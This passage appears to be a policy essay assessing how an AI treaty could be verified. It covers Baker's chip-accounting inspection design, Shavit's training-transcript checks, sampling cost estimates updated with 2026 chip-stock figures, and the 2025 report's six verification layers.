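The first warning is that inspectors gathering evidence of compliance may also learn secrets. A missile silo is big, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often inside a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. A large group of AI chips is as conspicuous as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many uses, and may serve commercial products one day and intelligence work the next. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power.

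Better monitoring can also mean better spying. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if combined with satellite pictures and hiring data. A government has to worry about what future AI systems will be able to infer from the data it hands over today.

Daley's third warning is that technical evidence can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. In the failed talks on a full test ban in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, but neither number was based on seismology. Opponents of a ban could also point out that a country might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody could say for certain how practical it was.

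In Daley's account, these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting it requires more intrusive inspections, which renew the fear of spying.

Daley doesn't measure how strong this loop is, and the nuclear record shows it can run the other way. The Soviets had once refused inspections for fear of espionage, but they accepted them in 1987 and more in 1991. Baker thinks experience with a limited system helps, because governments learn that the drawbacks are bearable.

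Technology might also weaken the loop. According to an article in Lawfare, one side could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without showing the data. The article calls this a great improvement on sending people to look at weapons. Daley accepts that such proofs can limit what a single check gives away. But nobody has shown that they would work across a whole inspection system against a hostile state, and governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

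### Can the precedents be added together?

These interactions are a problem for the way Baker uses precedents, because the "manageable" test is applied to one obstacle at a time. Suppose a government will sign a treaty if its total burden is no more than 10 points. It signs three treaties that each total 10. The first has 8 points for exposed secrets, the second has 8 for financial cost, and the third has 8 for legal change, with 1 point for each of the other two burdens. A new treaty with 8 points for all three totals 24, so the government refuses it, although each part has a precedent.

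The limit of 10 may also be too high for AI, since Baker expects governments to give up less for AI security than for nuclear security. Because of Daley's loop, reducing one burden can increase another.

The real treaties were less lopsided than the invented ones here, which supports Baker's case. IAEA inspections raised fears about industrial secrets, cost and sovereignty in a civilian industry with many private companies, and most of the world still accepted them. They are the closest to a single precedent for all three obstacles, but they didn't involve two military rivals opening their most valuable technology to each other. New START was between military rivals, but its inspectors visited only declared bases and mostly counted and measured.

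The political setting may not transfer either. Perry World House doubts that the superpowers' treaty-based approach can be rebuilt now that there are three nuclear "peers" instead of two.

Governments have revealed such locations, admitted such inspectors and accepted such powers, so Baker's nuclear precedents are a sound answer to anyone who says that no government ever would. They are much weaker evidence that the United States and China would accept all three together.

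## The inspection design, its cost estimates and Baker's 2025 revision

Baker's third kind of evidence is a worked example. An appendix to the 2023 report describes how inspectors could keep track of the world's advanced AI chips, mostly with methods that nuclear inspectors have used for decades. Baker includes it to show that a reliable system could exist, and stresses that it is "not a policy suggestion". The example covers only chip accounting, which means verifying how many AI chips there are, where they are and that nobody has altered them.

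The imagined treaty gives states three duties. They must make sure every AI chip has a unique identifier and whatever built-in features the treaty requires. They must report each chip, and each machine that makes chips, to an international organisation. They must also keep data-centre chips in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, except for limited time in transit.

### From factory to destruction

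Inspectors at the factory would want to know how many chips it makes. Baker suggests instruments on the machines, checks on the factory's purchases of materials, and monitors at its exits like those at Votkinsk and Magna. Inspectors would also compare the building with its floor plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and look for unreported chip-making machines. To find secret factories, they would rely on satellites, equipment suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections.

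Cameras and GPS trackers monitor the chips in transit. At the data centre, inspectors pick identifiers at random from the operator's list and ask to see those chips, much as New START inspectors used identifiers to check missiles against a declaration. An operator could claim that the requested chips had just left, so Baker would require sites to keep chips for a minimum time after delivery. The IAEA has a similar arrangement.

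Inspectors also have to look for chips that aren't on the list. They count the chips in the server rooms, search rooms that supposedly hold none, and watch the exits during the visit. They examine another random sample for signs of tampering, and cameras monitor the site between visits. The tools for finding whole data centres that a state hasn't declared are again satellites, purchase records and challenge inspections.

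At the end of a chip's life, inspectors watch its destruction, as American and Soviet inspectors did with missiles under the INF Treaty. Alternatively, the owner stores the chip until it is obsolete.

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. At least two checks cover every route to an undeclared site, at least two more cover keeping or using chips there, and informants could expose any of these violations. Three layers protect against tampering at declared sites: the random examinations, the cameras and the informants. Baker thinks some combinations of these checks would by themselves catch at least 90 per cent of attempts.

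Some of the layers could fail together, so their number is less reassuring than it sounds. For example, a challenge inspection would usually depend on a tip from an intelligence service. The design also suits new chips better than old ones, because chips that left the factory before the treaty have no verified history and somebody would have to trace them afterwards.

### Shavit's scheme for checking the training itself

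Baker relies on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) for a way to find out what the chips are doing.

In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a compact record of the model in its memory. The developer keeps a "training transcript", with enough detail about the data, code and intermediate versions of the model for someone else to repeat parts of the training. Inspectors pick a random chip from a directory of chips and their owners, read its record and ask which declared training run it belongs to. A record that fits no declared run is evidence of a secret one. If the record is matched to a declared run, the inspectors repeat part of that run to check whether it produces the model in the record.

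The scheme can work with a small sample because a large training run uses thousands of chips, and each would hold some of the evidence.

### How many chips to examine

Baker adapts a formula from Shavit to work out the size of the sample:

examinations a year = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips that inspectors can choose from, M is the number involved in a violation, p is the desired chance of catching it, and F is the number of inspection rounds per year. As with the IAEA's containers, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen chips was involved in the violation is (1 − M/N)^*n*. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for *n* gives the formula for one round.

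Baker deliberately assumes a huge stock of 2.5 billion chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 576,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation that requires 10,000 chips for a year.

When M is small beside N, inspectors must examine a share of all chips equal to about 2.3 divided by the chip-years that a violation needs. At 10,000 chip-years the share is 0.023 per cent, and at 1,000 it is 0.23 per cent, whether the world has a million chips or a billion. The share also stays the same if the cheat uses more chips for less time. A run on 12,000 chips for one month, for example, uses 1,000 chip-years. It calls for monthly checks of 2.3/12,000 of all chips, which add up to 2.3/1,000 over a year.

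Baker then compares the burden with that of nuclear inspections. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. The IAEA also checked 25,000 seals a year and, by Baker's rough guess, 140,000 other items. Even 576,000 chips would be only three or four times as many as the seals and other items combined.

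To estimate lost production, Baker takes nuclear power sales as 0.4 per cent of world output and assumes that each facility loses two days of production a year to inspections. The loss is about 0.002 per cent of world output. For AI, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Examining 0.023 per cent of chips then reduces the chips' total output by 0.006 per cent, about three times the nuclear figure. Baker treats figures that differ by less than a factor of ten as roughly similar.

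Baker calls these numbers very rough. The assumption that AI chips produce all world output makes the AI figure far too high. Other assumptions make it too low, because the estimate leaves out any interruption to chip factories and the cost of building new features into chips. It also assumes a violation of 10,000 chip-years, ten times the size of the PaLM run that Baker uses as a reference elsewhere.

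### The estimate with 2026 figures

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Shavit gives the H100's speed as about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.16 × 10^22 a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 3,170 chip-years at full speed. Real runs use chips at less than full speed, so they take more chip-years and are easier to detect.

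The table applies Baker's method to 15 million chips, with a 90 per cent chance of detection. The last column keeps the assumption that AI chips produce all world output. The comparable nuclear figure is 0.002 per cent.

| Size of the violation | Share of chips examined each year | Chips examined each year | World output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chip-years | 0.023% | 3,450 | 0.006% |
| 3,170 chip-years (10^26 operations) | 0.073% | 10,900 | 0.02% |
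| 1,000 chip-years | 0.23% | 34,500 | 0.06% |
| 317 chip-years (10^25 operations) | 0.73% | 109,000 | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 10^26 operations, the number of examinations is well below what the IAEA already manages, and the lost output is about nine times the nuclear figure before rounding, just inside Baker's limit. But that threshold may be too high. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) puts most of the Claude models released that year below 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^25 would raise the lost output to about 90 times the nuclear figure. That exceeds Baker's limit, but the loss would fall within it if AI chips produced no more than a ninth of world output, and they surely produce far less than that today. So the cost of inspections looks bearable even at the lower threshold.

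But Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the January figure is treated as the stock at the end of 2025, those rates imply about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Inspectors would then need to examine about 29,000 chips to catch a run of 10^26 operations.

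An H100-equivalent measures computing power, but inspectors would examine physical chips. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the combined power of 2 million H100s. If all chips were this powerful, inspectors would have fewer to choose from, but any secret run would also use fewer. The number of examinations would therefore stay the same, though each idle chip would cost its owner more.

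Most of the examinations would take place in the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone there and about 10 per cent to China. For an equal chance of catching the same violation in either country, inspectors would have to examine about seven American chips for every Chinese one. But they would have few owners to deal with, since five American companies owned 71 per cent of the computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

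These calculations assume that inspectors always recognise a chip used in a violation when they examine it. If they recognise only half of such chips, they need twice as many examinations. Inspectors who check only a chip's identity and condition will never detect that it was used to train a forbidden model, however many chips they sample. Sampling can therefore enforce rules on training only if chips keep trustworthy records of what they computed, or if inspectors have another way to find out.

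### From counting chips to accounting for their work

The 2025 report focuses on this problem. Baker wrote it with Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim. Three of the five worked at RAND, an American research organisation. They collected possible checks from the literature, looked for weaknesses in each and tried to fix them. They also interviewed 18 experts in fields including computer security, hardware and AI policy.

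The IAEA asks whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues expand this into four goals for AI. Inspectors must verify that:

- the declared training and use of models really happened as described;
- those models, data and code meet the rules;
- the declared uses account for all the work done in known data centres;
- nobody has a large hidden stock of AI chips.

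A cheater would choose whichever goal is easiest to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. The 2023 design mainly serves the last goal. That would be enough only for a simple cap on how many chips a country may own.

The 2025 report therefore moves from chip accounting to compute accounting, in which inspectors check that declared uses account for all the work done by the known chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that ran all year, and its owner declares training runs that should have taken 7,000 chip-years. The owner has to explain the other 3,000 chip-years. Baker and colleagues also considered tracking electricity, water or staff, but these have more unrelated uses than AI chips do.

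### Six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers. If fully developed, each should be able to meet all four goals on its own.

One layer uses features inside the AI chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate showing what code and data produced a model. Confidential Computing could let inspectors test a model without being able to copy it.

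Two layers use separate devices. Network taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could see whether it fits the declared work. Sensors would measure things like power use, so that inspectors could estimate the total work the chips did. Inspectors would also repeat random pieces of the declared work to check that it is genuine. This requires the same calculation to give the same answer twice, which differences in rounding can prevent. The report lists six such obstacles to repeating a finished model's work, with a fairly simple remedy for each.

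Inspectors could repeat the work in a "trusted cluster", a small computing facility that both sides guard. The inspectors can trust the result because they control the machines, while the host decides what information leaves the building, which might be only a "pass" or "fail". This is the report's closest equivalent to the cloth over warheads in New START inspections, but the report lists building such clusters as work still to be done.

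The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, all of which depend on people. Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254.

### What Baker changed their mind about

In 2023 Baker placed most hope in features built into chips. In their 2025 report, Baker and colleagues find that these face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". Researchers with little money have broken the security features of leading companies' products more than once. Chip designers have commercial reasons to put speed before security, an inspector may not trust the company that made the chip, and many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, about 800 times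 the IAEA's annual verification budget in 2022. The 2023 estimate of inspection costs does not include this kind of expense.

Rapid growth in computing power makes the problem less daunting. The world's computing power tripled in 2025, so chips that existed at the start of that year provided only about a third of it by the end. If a secure design became standard, most computing power could run on it within a year or two, without a mass replacement of existing chips. But someone first has to produce a secure design and persuade the leading manufacturers to adopt it.

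Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties because owners can add them to existing chips and device makers can design them for security alone. But precise monitoring might take one device per chip, or millions in total. The most thorough network taps would also require changes to the equipment around the chips. Sensors can only estimate what a chip has done. If they left even 5 per cent of the work in a data centre of 100,000 H100s unexplained, the gap would be 5,000 chip-years of computing each year, more than a run of 10^26 operations needs.

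Checks that rely on staff are the closest to ready because they need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work. A government could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and AI may reduce the number of staff it needs. Counting the three staff-based layers separately among the six may also overstate their independence. If each independently caught 60 per cent of violations, together they would catch about 94 per cent. If the same intimidation silenced whistleblowers, interviewees and potential spies, the combined rate could be close to 60 per cent.

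The 2023 design included several methods borrowed from nuclear inspections: satellite images, cameras, floor-plan checks and searches for undeclared sites. The 2025 report also reduces these to supplements, a category for methods that are too narrow to meet any of the four goals or that a determined state could clearly get around. It keeps the random checks that follow chips from factory to destruction as one of the main ways to rule out hidden data centres.

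### What exists so far

Parts of the technology are already in use. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing for their AI chips, mainly to protect customers' data. Developers have also released a limited form of the signed certificates as open-source software. In 2023, Choi and colleagues separately demonstrated a method for checking training transcripts.

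The nearest thing to a trial of treaty verification is a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. They used Confidential Computing to run AI safety tests confidentially. The result is encouraging for checking that a declared model meets the rules. But Anthropic took part willingly, so the pilot is weak evidence of how well the method would work against a government that wanted to cheat.

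Most of the technical problems listed in the 2025 report were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The main exception was research on secure devices attached to AI chips, which received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. Funders announced a further $2–10 million for hardware-based methods in 2025. Baker and colleagues recommend more development and pilots, then having the world's best security teams try to break the results, and only then mass production.
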